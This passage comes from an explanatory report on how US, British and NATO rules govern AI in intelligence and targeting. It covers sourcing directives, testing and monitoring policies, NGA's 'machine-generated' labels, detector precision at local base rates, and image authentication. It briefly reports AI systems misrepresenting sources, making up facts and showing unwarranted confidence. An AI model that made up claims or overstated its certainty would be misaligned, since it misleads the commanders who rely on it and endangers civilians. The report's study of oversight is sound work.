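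A saved copy of the answer and the passages the model retrieved would be more useful, because a reader could check whether the model misrepresented a report without having to reproduce the error. Directive 206 already requires agencies to preserve a record of changeable or short-lived sources for at least a year, and ODNI's examples include the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 this presumably meant a chat between people, but the reason for keeping the transcript applies equally to a chatbot.

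### The cost in time

Much of a citation is clerical work that software should do well, such as copying the date, identifier and web address. This partly answers the objection that nobody can write nine careful sentences and three endnotes while a target is moving. According to Authentic8's product sheet *Silo Citation* (2026), the standard's citations have 11 formats, which analysts previously completed entirely by hand. Authentic8 has a reason to stress that burden, because it sells a browser tool that it says does the job in two clicks. The tool cannot reliably decide whether a page supports the claim, which takes judgement.

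The directives also allow for haste. ODNI counts timeliness among its five main analytic standards, alongside objectivity, and agencies apply the standards to suit a product's purpose and production timeline. An agency can ask for an exemption for a type of product if mission demands will consistently prevent compliance. In a crisis, or during urgent unit-level military operations, analysts may send out a product without all its sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing as soon as feasible, within 30 days.

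These allowances address the complaint that the rules are impossible to follow in war. They are less useful to the commander, who may have ordered a strike 29 days before the endnotes arrive. The later version, with endnotes, helps investigators and may prevent future mistakes. To inform the decision itself, the first version would need to include at least the evidence, its date, the main assumption and what the AI did, but the allowances do not guarantee that it will include any of these.

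An agency can decide that a report broke the rules even years after circulating it. In February 2026, the CIA announced that its director had ordered it to retract or substantially revise 19 products after a review of hundreds from the past decade, according to *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026). The agency said the products failed to meet standards of tradecraft and political independence. One of the three it released dated from the Obama administration. The episode had no obvious connection to AI, and reviewers whom a president appoints may have political motives of their own.

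### Proposals to adapt the rules, and revisions since 2024

*Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that ODNI's standards need work. It says they suit a world of scarce secrets and long written reports, and that tradecraft can turn into a performance for the bureaucracy. It points out that relevance to the decision-maker comes fifth among the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. It proposes keeping the core principles and modernising them for analysts who work with AI and enormous data flows. It notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points per second by 2023.

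The complaint that citations can be made for show is fair, and more pressing now that software can generate endnotes as easily as the report itself. But this does not justify citing less, because with so much data, a commander is less likely to know the sources personally and depends more on a short, accurate account of them. The argument based on the order of the nine standards seems weak, because ODNI does not rank them.

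ODNI's 2024 open-source intelligence strategy tasked practitioners with testing generative AI and developing the tradecraft for it, according to The Washington Times (2024). Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's open-source executive, told GovCIO Media & Research that the new Standard 206-01 was "the first of several updates" to guidance.

None of the three documents seems to have been publicly replaced. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed Directive 206 with its 2015 date and Standard 206-01 with its December 2024 date. The list is incomplete evidence because it omits technical amendments to Directive 203, including one that requires annual training in the analytic standards. An entry on an official website, *ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025), is dated March 2025 but refers to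 the same Standard 206-01. A technical amendment updated Directive 505 to reflect executive orders of January 2025.

The rules may change again. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, carries a notice that all intelligence community policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The notice gives no end date for the review and does not mention AI.

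## Defence ministries' rules for the AI systems they use

Defence ministries' rules on AI mostly cover how officials should design, test and approve a software system before anyone relies on it, and how they should monitor it afterwards. ODNI's Directives 203 and 206, by contrast, apply to intelligence products, so analysts have to follow them for each report.

These two kinds of rule produce different records. For the suspected missile launcher, a system record might show that testers ran the vision model on 5,000 images and found 90% of its launcher labels correct. A product record would show that this particular label came from one frame, taken at dusk, with branches over half the truck. A commander would need the system record to know how often the model is right, and the product record to know that this truck was harder to identify than most in the test.

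### The Pentagon's principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, reprints the principles' definitions.

The Pentagon defines "traceable" to mean that "relevant personnel" appropriately understand an AI system's technology, development and methods of operation, and can audit its data sources, methods and design documents. An intelligence analyst might expect the word to mean that a reader can follow a claim back to its source, but most of the definition concerns how people built the system. "Data sources" could include the drone video a system uses in the field as well as the images that trained it, but the principle does not require the video's date or origin to appear beside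 a label. The relevant personnel could be engineers or auditors, so a system might satisfy the principle even if a commander could not trace any of its claims to a source.

"Reliable" means that an AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. This definition suits a model that finds vehicles in images, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot because users decide what to ask. For example, testers may have checked how well the chatbot summarises reports but not how well it identifies cargo.

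### Does Directive 3000.09 reach decision support?

Directive 3000.09 applies across the department, including the combatant commands. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes systems that "are not weapon systems".

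However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise selected targets. Decision-support software does all of these things, so whether the directive covers it depends on whether it is part of a weapon system. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes a weapon and the related equipment it needs to function.

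The directive clearly covers an armed drone that highlights trucks for its operator. It probably doesn't apply if Maven highlights the same truck on a headquarters map and the staff later assign an aircraft to it, even if the same vision model produced both labels. A lawyer could argue that Maven is related equipment because the aircraft needs a target list, but by that reasoning almost everything in a headquarters would be part of a weapon system.

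Where the directive applies, systems must go through realistic trials that give "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The directive sets no figure for sufficient confidence and leaves work on minimum thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering. After a system enters service, its owner must provide for monitoring so that changes in the system or its surroundings lead to new tests. If an enemy repainted its vehicles, as in the example from Tomsett and colleagues, this rule should trigger a retest.

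The directive gives less detail about what an operator sees when deciding on one target. The display must be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and make clear how to turn functions on and off. Status might mean that the camera works and the tracker has a lock. The directive does not require the display to show how likely it is that the truck is a launcher, or how old the image is. The requirement for auditable data sources will probably help someone investigating a strike more than the operator deciding whether to carry it out.

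### The case for speed

On 9 January, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). The title uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy covers much more than weapons. One of its seven leading projects will develop AI agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

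The strategy describes military AI as a race that the side that learns faster will win. It argues that troops should not be using models that are months or years old, because commercial models are improving so quickly. It calls for small teams to give operators software, gather feedback within days and release updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intended.

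This argument has some merit. A thoroughly documented old model may make more mistakes than an undocumented new one, and field use exposes problems that testers never thought of.

But quick feedback makes a system more accurate only if somebody finds out whether its outputs were right. When software labels a truck as a launcher and an aircraft destroys it, the operator can report the same day that the software was fast and easy to use. Establishing whether the truck was a launcher may take weeks or prove impossible. The strategy requires metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and says that usage and impact will largely decide future funding. None of these is an error rate, although a careful measure of mission impact could include one.

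The strategy's position on testing is ambiguous. It calls for the department to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, test and evaluation, certification and contracting, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read literally, the first phrase is about removing obstacles to testing, but the second implies that testing is itself an obstacle. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are departmental policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of them, but not the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapon programmes.

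The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to be available to the force within 30 days of their public release. Whether this leaves enough time for testing depends largely on preparation. Suppose 90% of the current model's launcher labels are correct. If staff check only 50 labels from its replacement and find 46 correct (92%), the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 81% to 97%, so the new model could easily be worse. If they check 1,000 and find 920 correct, the interval narrows to about 90% to 94%, and the new model is probably at least as good. A unit that already has 1,000 suitable images with known answers could run the larger test in a day, but one that has to collect them first will probably miss the deadline.

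A section of the strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" changes what the department means by responsible AI. Models must be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. The department's AI office had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. A benchmark of how often a model's statements match their sources would be very useful to a commander, but the strategy ties objectivity to a lack of ideological bias, and a model without political bias can still make up facts, such as what a ship is carrying.

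Some critics argue that the department can be both fast and careful. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He argues that testing helps operators understand what a system can and cannot do. On this view, a commander who knows where a model fails can use it faster, because there is less to check in the cases it handles well. This seems right for a system with a stable task, but the benefit shrinks if the model changes every month, because the list of known failures goes out of date.

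The head of Special Operations Command, where the analyst in the ship case worked, has also urged caution. Admiral Frank Bradley said troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, and that operators must be confident it will be applied only where they intend (National Herald, *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*). In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is relevant to Directive 3000.09, which treats a weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target, however little evidence the operator has seen.

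### The audit of October 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out these policies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), published on 14 October, describes how a central AI office issues guidance, which the military services and agencies put into practice. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. The central office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one level lower.

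GAO concluded that the office has problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum where the department's organisations discuss responsible AI.

Press accounts of the audit give more figures. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 pieces of work in a 2022 plan on responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The forum did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, only three of the Responsible AI Division's ten authorised posts were filled, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. They said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had crowded out the forum's meetings.

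GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets, which date from 2021, are a memo and "not a department instruction". Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to support percentages for all 378. The answers on monitoring are still worrying, because without it the department may not notice when a model's accuracy in the field falls below its test results.

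The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. GAO said on 22 October that the department had not yet carried them out, but eight days is very little time to write a charter or hire anyone. GAO has also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, described in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One is to define each organisation's duties in AI collaboration, and the other is to assign an owner and a timeline for identifying the AI workforce.

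Congress's annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to form a team to assess and oversee its AI models and to develop a common framework for those assessments.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. It expressly covers software that detects objects for surveillance and decision-support tools that develop courses of action (candidate plans for a commander). British staff therefore don't have to ask, as American staff do, whether a targeting map is part of a weapon.

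The policy does not cover common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if the material they produce carries little risk, though users remain responsible for checking the output. But the risk can change after the material is produced, as it did with the formatted report on the Chinese ship.

Confidence in a system must be in proportion to how much people rely on it, both before and during use. "Risk owners" judge whether there is adequate evidence for that confidence. When a fast-changing environment creates considerable uncertainty, they must understand that uncertainty and communicate the risks to everyone involved in the operation. Such a warning might cover every output for months, and would not single out the one truck that was difficult for the model to identify.

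For AI components with major or higher risk, staff should record why they chose AI over existing technology and get agreement from the appropriate level of management. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. These officers help decide whether a system is fit for use, but the person who receives an output still has to decide whether to believe it.

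Three provisions are closer to the intelligence rules. Products made with AI must be labelled as such. For high-risk products, information on how people developed, used and assured the AI should be available to whoever owns the risk of the resulting decision. Where AI gives an operator "advice", staff should identify alternative sources of information and their provenance. The ministry's reason for this last provision is that it shows how much influence the AI may have. An officer who also has a patrol report and fresh imagery depends less on the software than one who has only the software. However, the alternative sources may not be the ones the AI used to produce its advice.

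JSP 936 defines "must" as compulsory and "should" as recommended good practice, so of these three provisions only the label is compulsory. The document itself carries such a label, a note stating that "an AI/Human partnership" helped produce the cover page and foreword and that humans alone wrote the rest. The note does not specify what the software did on those pages.

The cover note calls the policy in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will do so. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says follows a system's life stage by stage.

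### NATO, and one recommendation on a commander's desk

NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 has six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle is worded much like the Pentagon's. Both require well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life, and NATO's adds NATO or national certification. In February 2023 the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board started work on a certification standard, which it planned to finish that year. Certification would be most useful to an ally that receives a system it did not test.

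The table compares what each set of rules requires for a system and for a single output, such as a recommendation to strike the truck.

| Rules | Do they cover decision support? | What they require for the system | What must accompany one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles (2020) | Yes | Tests within defined uses, auditable data sources | Nothing specific |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | Realistic tests, monitoring in service | System status, but no source or likelihood |
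| Pentagon strategy (2026) | Yes | Rapid updates, metrics for speed, use and impact | Nothing specific |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Evidence in proportion to reliance | A statement that AI was used (other sources recommended) |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | Tests and certification within defined uses | Nothing specific |

A recommendation could therefore comply with the American or NATO rules and still reach a commander without its sources or any indication of its uncertainty. In Britain it would need a label, and it would be good practice to include other sources to compare it with.

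Rules for systems could close much of this gap. A ministry could refuse to approve decision-support software unless every target entry shows the date and origin of its evidence and a likelihood that testers have checked for calibration. Testers would have to examine those fields as well as the labels, since a correct label with a wrong date could still send an aircraft to a place a launcher left last week. Most of the extra work would come before deployment, so the requirement need not slow commanders much during an operation. The requirement would be harder to meet for a chatbot that answers any question, because nobody can test its stated likelihoods on every subject in advance.

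## Imagery reports labelled as made by machine

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, labels each report made by software. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said that a template around every such product now reads "machine-generated GEOINT". GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, is what people or software learn from imagery and maps. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Whitworth said the label means a product "has not been touched by human hands", and that he suggested these products circulate at the highest levels of government.

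The agency has more imagery than its analysts can look at. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, told Congress that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Whitworth, whom she succeeded in November 2025, told the Defense Writers Group (2024) that computer vision and better archiving had cut the work on one product about the war in Gaza from about 600 staff hours to about 200.

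NGA has not published a full description of how it makes a machine-generated product, but its officials have described most of the steps. Ordinarily, a computer-vision model searches the image and an analyst then works out what the objects it found mean, as Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, describes in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. For a machine-generated product, software presumably fills in a standard report from the model's findings and sends it out without an analyst interpreting them. For the truck, the report might consist of a picture, a grid reference and the words "missile launcher".

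### What a commander can learn from the label

The label includes a small matrix that, according to Whitworth, shows whether a machine disseminated the product or did the "exploitation" of the image, which means working out what the image shows. If software only sent the product out, an analyst may still have identified the launcher, but if software did the exploitation, nobody has confirmed that the truck is a launcher. An analyst's involvement would be hard to reconcile with Whitworth's statement that labelled products are entirely machine-generated. NGA declined to release the template, so outsiders can't tell how it handles products made by both analysts and software.

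Software generates the annotation from information in the product, according to an NGA spokesperson, so no analyst has to remember to add it. In the ship case, officials discovered the chatbot's role only after they looked into the report, but a commander who sees NGA's label knows immediately to ask for an analyst to look at the image. Whitworth wanted readers to ask such questions, and he said that in targeting a human may need to double-check the model.

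Readers may not have long to act on the label. Whitworth said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour. Even if a cell of 20 people split the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per target. It is also unclear what counts as touching a product, so an analyst's quick approval might be enough to remove the label.

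None of the public descriptions of the label mentions the model's version, its test conditions, its error rate or the date of the image. The date may well appear elsewhere in the report, and ODNI already asks analysts who cite an AI tool to give its version and measured performance. But a commander who sees only the label would have none of this information.

If a new release starts to confuse milk tankers with launchers, staff need the version number to find every report it produced. The date of the imagery matters because a launcher can drive away within minutes and readers may overestimate how fresh the imagery is. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a growing belief that AI can deliver almost constant awareness, which NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, considers unrealistic. Early in the war with Iran, the satellite company Planet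 said it would hold back images of some parts of the Middle East for 14 days, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

### Why most alarms from a good detector can be wrong

Of the missing items, the error rate would probably help a commander most, but only if it gives the share of alarms that are wrong. For example, suppose an area has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and a detector finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones (2% of 9,900), so only about 31% of its alarms are correct.

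This detector is useful because a flagged vehicle is 31 times as likely to be a launcher as one picked at random. But its supplier could truthfully advertise much better figures. It finds 90% of launchers and classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so it is 98% accurate. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 100 launchers.

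The commander has to decide what to do about the alarms, so the label should give the share of alarms that are correct, which is the precision at the local base rate. An alarm multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 0.90/0.02 = 45. In this area, the odds rise from 1:99 to 45:99, which is the same 31% probability. The table shows how the same detector would perform elsewhere.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
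|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (farmland far from the front) | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 (the example above) | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 2,000 (a known missile base) | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |

NGA would therefore need to measure the figure for each area and update it as the fighting moves.

Nobody knows how many launchers are in a war zone, but staff can directly estimate the share of alarms that are correct. They could pick 100 of the past week's alarms at random and check each one against other evidence. If 31 are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 23% to 41%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that an alarm alone can't justify a strike. At five minutes each, the checks would take analysts a little over eight hours in total.

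The alarms still save work, since a drone crew can check 288 vehicles far more easily than 10,000. But attacking all 288 would destroy 198 vehicles that are not launchers, some of them probably with civilians inside.

A second look can help a great deal. If a different sensor and model have the same error rates and make unrelated mistakes, they will flag 81 of the 90 launchers and about 4 of the 198 other vehicles, so about 95% of the vehicles flagged twice will be launchers. But if staff run a second satellite image through the same model, its mistakes will be related to the first ones. A milk tanker that looked like a launcher in the morning will probably look like one in the afternoon, so two alarms may be little better evidence than one.

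The detector also misses 10 launchers, and labels on its alarms can't show this. Such misses might persist because of how NGA improves its models. Baker describes a cycle in which computer vision helps analysts choose images to look at, and their observations then go back into the AI systems. If analysts look mainly at images that the software has picked out, they will seldom see a launcher it missed, and the models won't learn from the mistake. Having analysts also check a small random sample of images without alarms would help correct this.

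### Why confidence scores stay high in unfamiliar conditions

The new camouflage pattern in Tomsett and colleagues' example is a case of distribution shift, in which a model works on data unlike its training data. The model's confidence scores often stay high anyway, partly because of how they are usually calculated.

A typical vision model first computes a raw score *z* for each label it has learned. It then converts these into shares that add up to 100%:

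Score for label *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Raw scores of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "fuel truck" and 0 for "tank" give the launcher a 94% share. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 give it the same share, because only the differences between the raw scores matter. The 94% means that "launcher" fits much better than the other available labels. A mobile crane may fit all three labels badly and still be labelled a launcher with a high share.

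Many detectors have an extra label for "none of these", but they learned it from what was in the training images. Training also adjusts a model to give the correct label a high score on those images, and nothing in ordinary training would lower its scores on kinds of image that were not in the training set.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, publicly described an experimental target-recognition program that its developers had trained on images of a single surface-to-surface missile, taken at an oblique angle. The program then received images of several missiles from another sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data. These figures come from one experiment with an immature program and can't be applied to current systems, but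 changes of camera angle are common in military surveillance.

Published figures for Maven show a similar fall. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure dropped below 30%. These figures don't include how often Maven mistook other things for tanks, so readers can't use them to work out what share of its tank identifications were correct. Maven's models have also changed since then.

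The newer public figures mostly measure speed and use. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that Maven had 20,000 active users, that NGA was sifting through millions of detections a day, and that the models' latency, the delay in producing a result, had improved by 80% in a year. He described telling combatants from non-combatants as the most vital task in targeting, but said the best way to judge a year's work was to measure "how quickly you're running inference" (running the models on new data). Faster inference gives analysts more time to check the results, but it does not make the results more accurate.

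NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that can "meet or exceed" human performance among the objectives Maven has helped commands with. It gives no numbers or test conditions, and the wording could describe either an aim or an achievement. There seems to be no public accuracy figure for Maven newer than Bloomberg's. NGA may have good reason to keep such figures from the public, because an enemy would like to know when the models fail, but this reason does not apply to a classified report whose readers have clearance.

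A fuller label for the truck, with invented details, could still be short:

> This report is machine-generated, and no analyst has checked the identification. Model 7.2 produced it from an image taken at 06:40 local time on 3 May 2026. In April, analysts checked 100 of the model's launcher alarms in this area and found that 31 were right. The model has not been tested in snow.

### What accreditation covers

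NGA uses the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), which Whitworth announced as a pilot in August 2024, to examine models before people rely on them. NGA (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of how sound a programme's methods are for developing and testing its models. Good methods make errors less likely, but people reading a report still need to know how reliable a particular model output is.

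By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used in its own Maven programme and one developed by another part of the intelligence community. It had also set criteria for a "model card", a document that typically describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results. The cards would give readers much of the information the label lacks, if readers had access to them. Adding the model's name and a link to its card to the label would take little effort.

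Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that NGA would expect an accredited model behind anything used for "GEOINT levels of certainty", such as a judgement that an identification is probable. If the agency enforces this, "probable" on a machine-generated report will at least mean that someone examined how developers tested the model. The model may still be unreliable in the area where the truck is. For example, the detector in the table could be accredited even though 96% of its alarms over farmland are false.

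In 2026 NGA opened accreditation to industry on a larger scale. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that a campaign to accredit computer-vision models was due to run until 21 July. Markham said NGA "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced AI models from scratch, and asked companies to do it. An agency that buys its models knows less about their training than one that builds them, so careful examination is more valuable. NGA does not appear to have published the names or test scores of any models that passed.

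The agency has also set up a Rapid Capabilities Office to buy technology in weeks instead of years. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) quotes Bredenkamp as saying the office will "take more acquisition risk to reduce our operational risk". That may be a sensible trade if an untested tool only sets the order in which an analyst opens images. But if the tool writes reports no analyst will read, the people who use those reports bear the risk of a hasty purchase. Bredenkamp also promised a framework covering AI governance, which NGA had still not released in mid-June.

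### The CIA's autonomous report

In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis announced a report that seems to go beyond images, but accounts differ on how much people contributed to it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", and Semafor described it similarly. Defense One reported only that the agency had used AI to generate it. These accounts do not give the report's subject or readers, and it is not publicly known whether it carried a label like NGA's. "Fully autonomous" could mean that software chose the topic, gathered the evidence and sent out the result, or only that nobody edited the draft.

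Ellis also said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help to draft their key judgements. These statements are hard to reconcile, because key judgements are a report's main conclusions. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft has to notice what is wrong with it, which may be harder than reaching an independent view. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that the models produce many "convincing-but-wrong" hypotheses.

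A written report is harder to label than a set of detections. Testers can count how often the label "launcher" is right, but a report may contain 20 claims of different kinds, such as a date, a person's motive and a forecast. Even if each claim had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were unrelated, the chance that all 20 were right would be only 36% (0.95 to the power of 20). Marking the report "machine-generated" would not show readers which claims were wrong. For such a report, a source for each claim is more useful than an overall error rate.

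NGA will face the same difficulty if its machine-generated products include more prose. Whitworth said in 2025 that the agency was starting to train industry's best models on its past reports. When he announced the accreditation pilot, he said it was for computer vision. An accredited detector could therefore supply the facts for a paragraph written by an unaccredited language model.

### Whether the image is genuine

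So far the detector has examined a real picture, but fake satellite images have become easy to make. According to DW, anyone can now take a real image from Google Earth and use AI to add destruction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* describes how its author used a Google Earth feature to create a false Russian missile silo beside a real one. The author doubts that such images would influence targeting on their own and worries more about public panic.

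That seems right for pictures from the government's own satellites, which few outsiders can interfere with. Commercial images are somewhat more exposed. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that about 400,000 vetted users can get them directly through an NGA portal as soon as the agency does. Staff also look at social media pictures, which have no such protection.

Content credentials are one technical way to record an image's stated origin and detect later changes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows* (2026) lists Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that have adopted it. A camera or program computes a hash, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters a single pixel. It then puts the hash into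 a record with the image's stated origin and any declared edits, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the image has not changed since it was signed, and the signer had the secret key.

SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* describes a colour picture of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base, which the Chinese AI company MizarVision posted on 28 February 2026, the first day of American strikes on Iran. It closely resembled a picture that the satellite company Vantor had released earlier that day from a satellite that takes only black-and-white images. Vantor concluded that someone had coloured its picture with AI. If Vantor had digitally signed the original, the coloured copy would not have matched the signature. A failed check proves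 only that the image has changed, and the ship may still have been burning.

Credentials are less useful against someone who removes them. The Tehran Times published a picture that appeared to show a destroyed American radar base in Qatar, but it was an altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. A forger would not have kept a credential that gave the true location. Most pictures online have no credentials, so a missing credential proves little. An unsigned image would be a serious warning inside a military network where every sensor signs its images.

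Invisible watermarks can sometimes reveal that an image is AI-generated when credentials do not. Agence France-Presse detected SynthID, the watermark that Google's AI tools embed in their images, in a fake satellite image from the war (Taipei Times, 2026). The image also contained gibberish coordinates. A forger who used a tool without a watermark and copied real coordinates would have left neither clue.

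A valid signature does not guarantee that the recorded time and place are right. If an enemy feeds a drone false navigation signals, the drone can sign a genuine picture with the wrong coordinates. Damien Tyrrell of the drone company Shield AI said at a conference covered by SpaceWatch.Global that bad data a system trusts is worse than no data. A seller of satellite images pointed out to SpaceNews that staff can check a picture against the satellite's known orbit. Drones have no fixed orbit, so this check does not work for their pictures.

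A credential also cannot establish that the scene is what it appears to be. Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable and wooden tanks as decoys, and Russia has painted exact outlines of its bombers on runways, according to Scientific American. A satellite could photograph one of these outlines and sign the picture with the correct time and place. The credential would be valid, and a detector might well label the outline as a bomber. A radar image would give staff a better chance of spotting the decoy, since flat paint reflects radar very differently from a large metal aircraft.

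## British guidance on stating uncertainty, and a study of AI in intelligence

British and American analysts use fixed sets of words to tell a commander how likely something is, such as that a bomber on a runway is only a painted outline. Each word stands for a range of probabilities. The British set, called the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the American set is in ODNI's Directive 203.

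| British term | Approximate range | Closest American terms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
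| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scales differ most on "unlikely". Suppose a British and an American analyst both put the chance that a bridge is mined at 42%. The American calls this "unlikely", and the British analyst calls it a "realistic possibility". A commander who receives both reports may think the analysts disagree, and will probably be more careful at the bridge after reading the British one.

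The gaps between the British ranges hardly matter if analysts round to the nearest five percentage points, although no term then covers 50%. Software often produces figures such as 52% or 78%, so anyone using it to convert those figures into Yardstick terms must also decide how it should round them.

NATO has a third scale. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) gives the midpoint of "highly likely" as 85% in Britain and 95% in NATO. If both sets of analysts are well calibrated, British judgements with that label will be wrong about three times as often as NATO ones.

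The Yardstick is also meant to stop analysts from writing sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating it. Chatbots readily produce such sentences, so the rule is at least as useful for their drafts as for analysts' own.

### A likely judgement on thin evidence

British analysts state their confidence separately, as an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. They base the rating on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then add a short statement of what remains uncertain, what effect this has and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence.

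Here is an invented example:

> It is likely (55–75%) that the enemy brigade will cross the river by Friday. We have low analytical confidence in this judgement because it rests on a deserter who left the brigade nine days ago, and on a language model's summary of 40 intercepts that no analyst has read in full. The brigade's orders may have changed since the deserter left. Images of bridging equipment near the river would increase our confidence.

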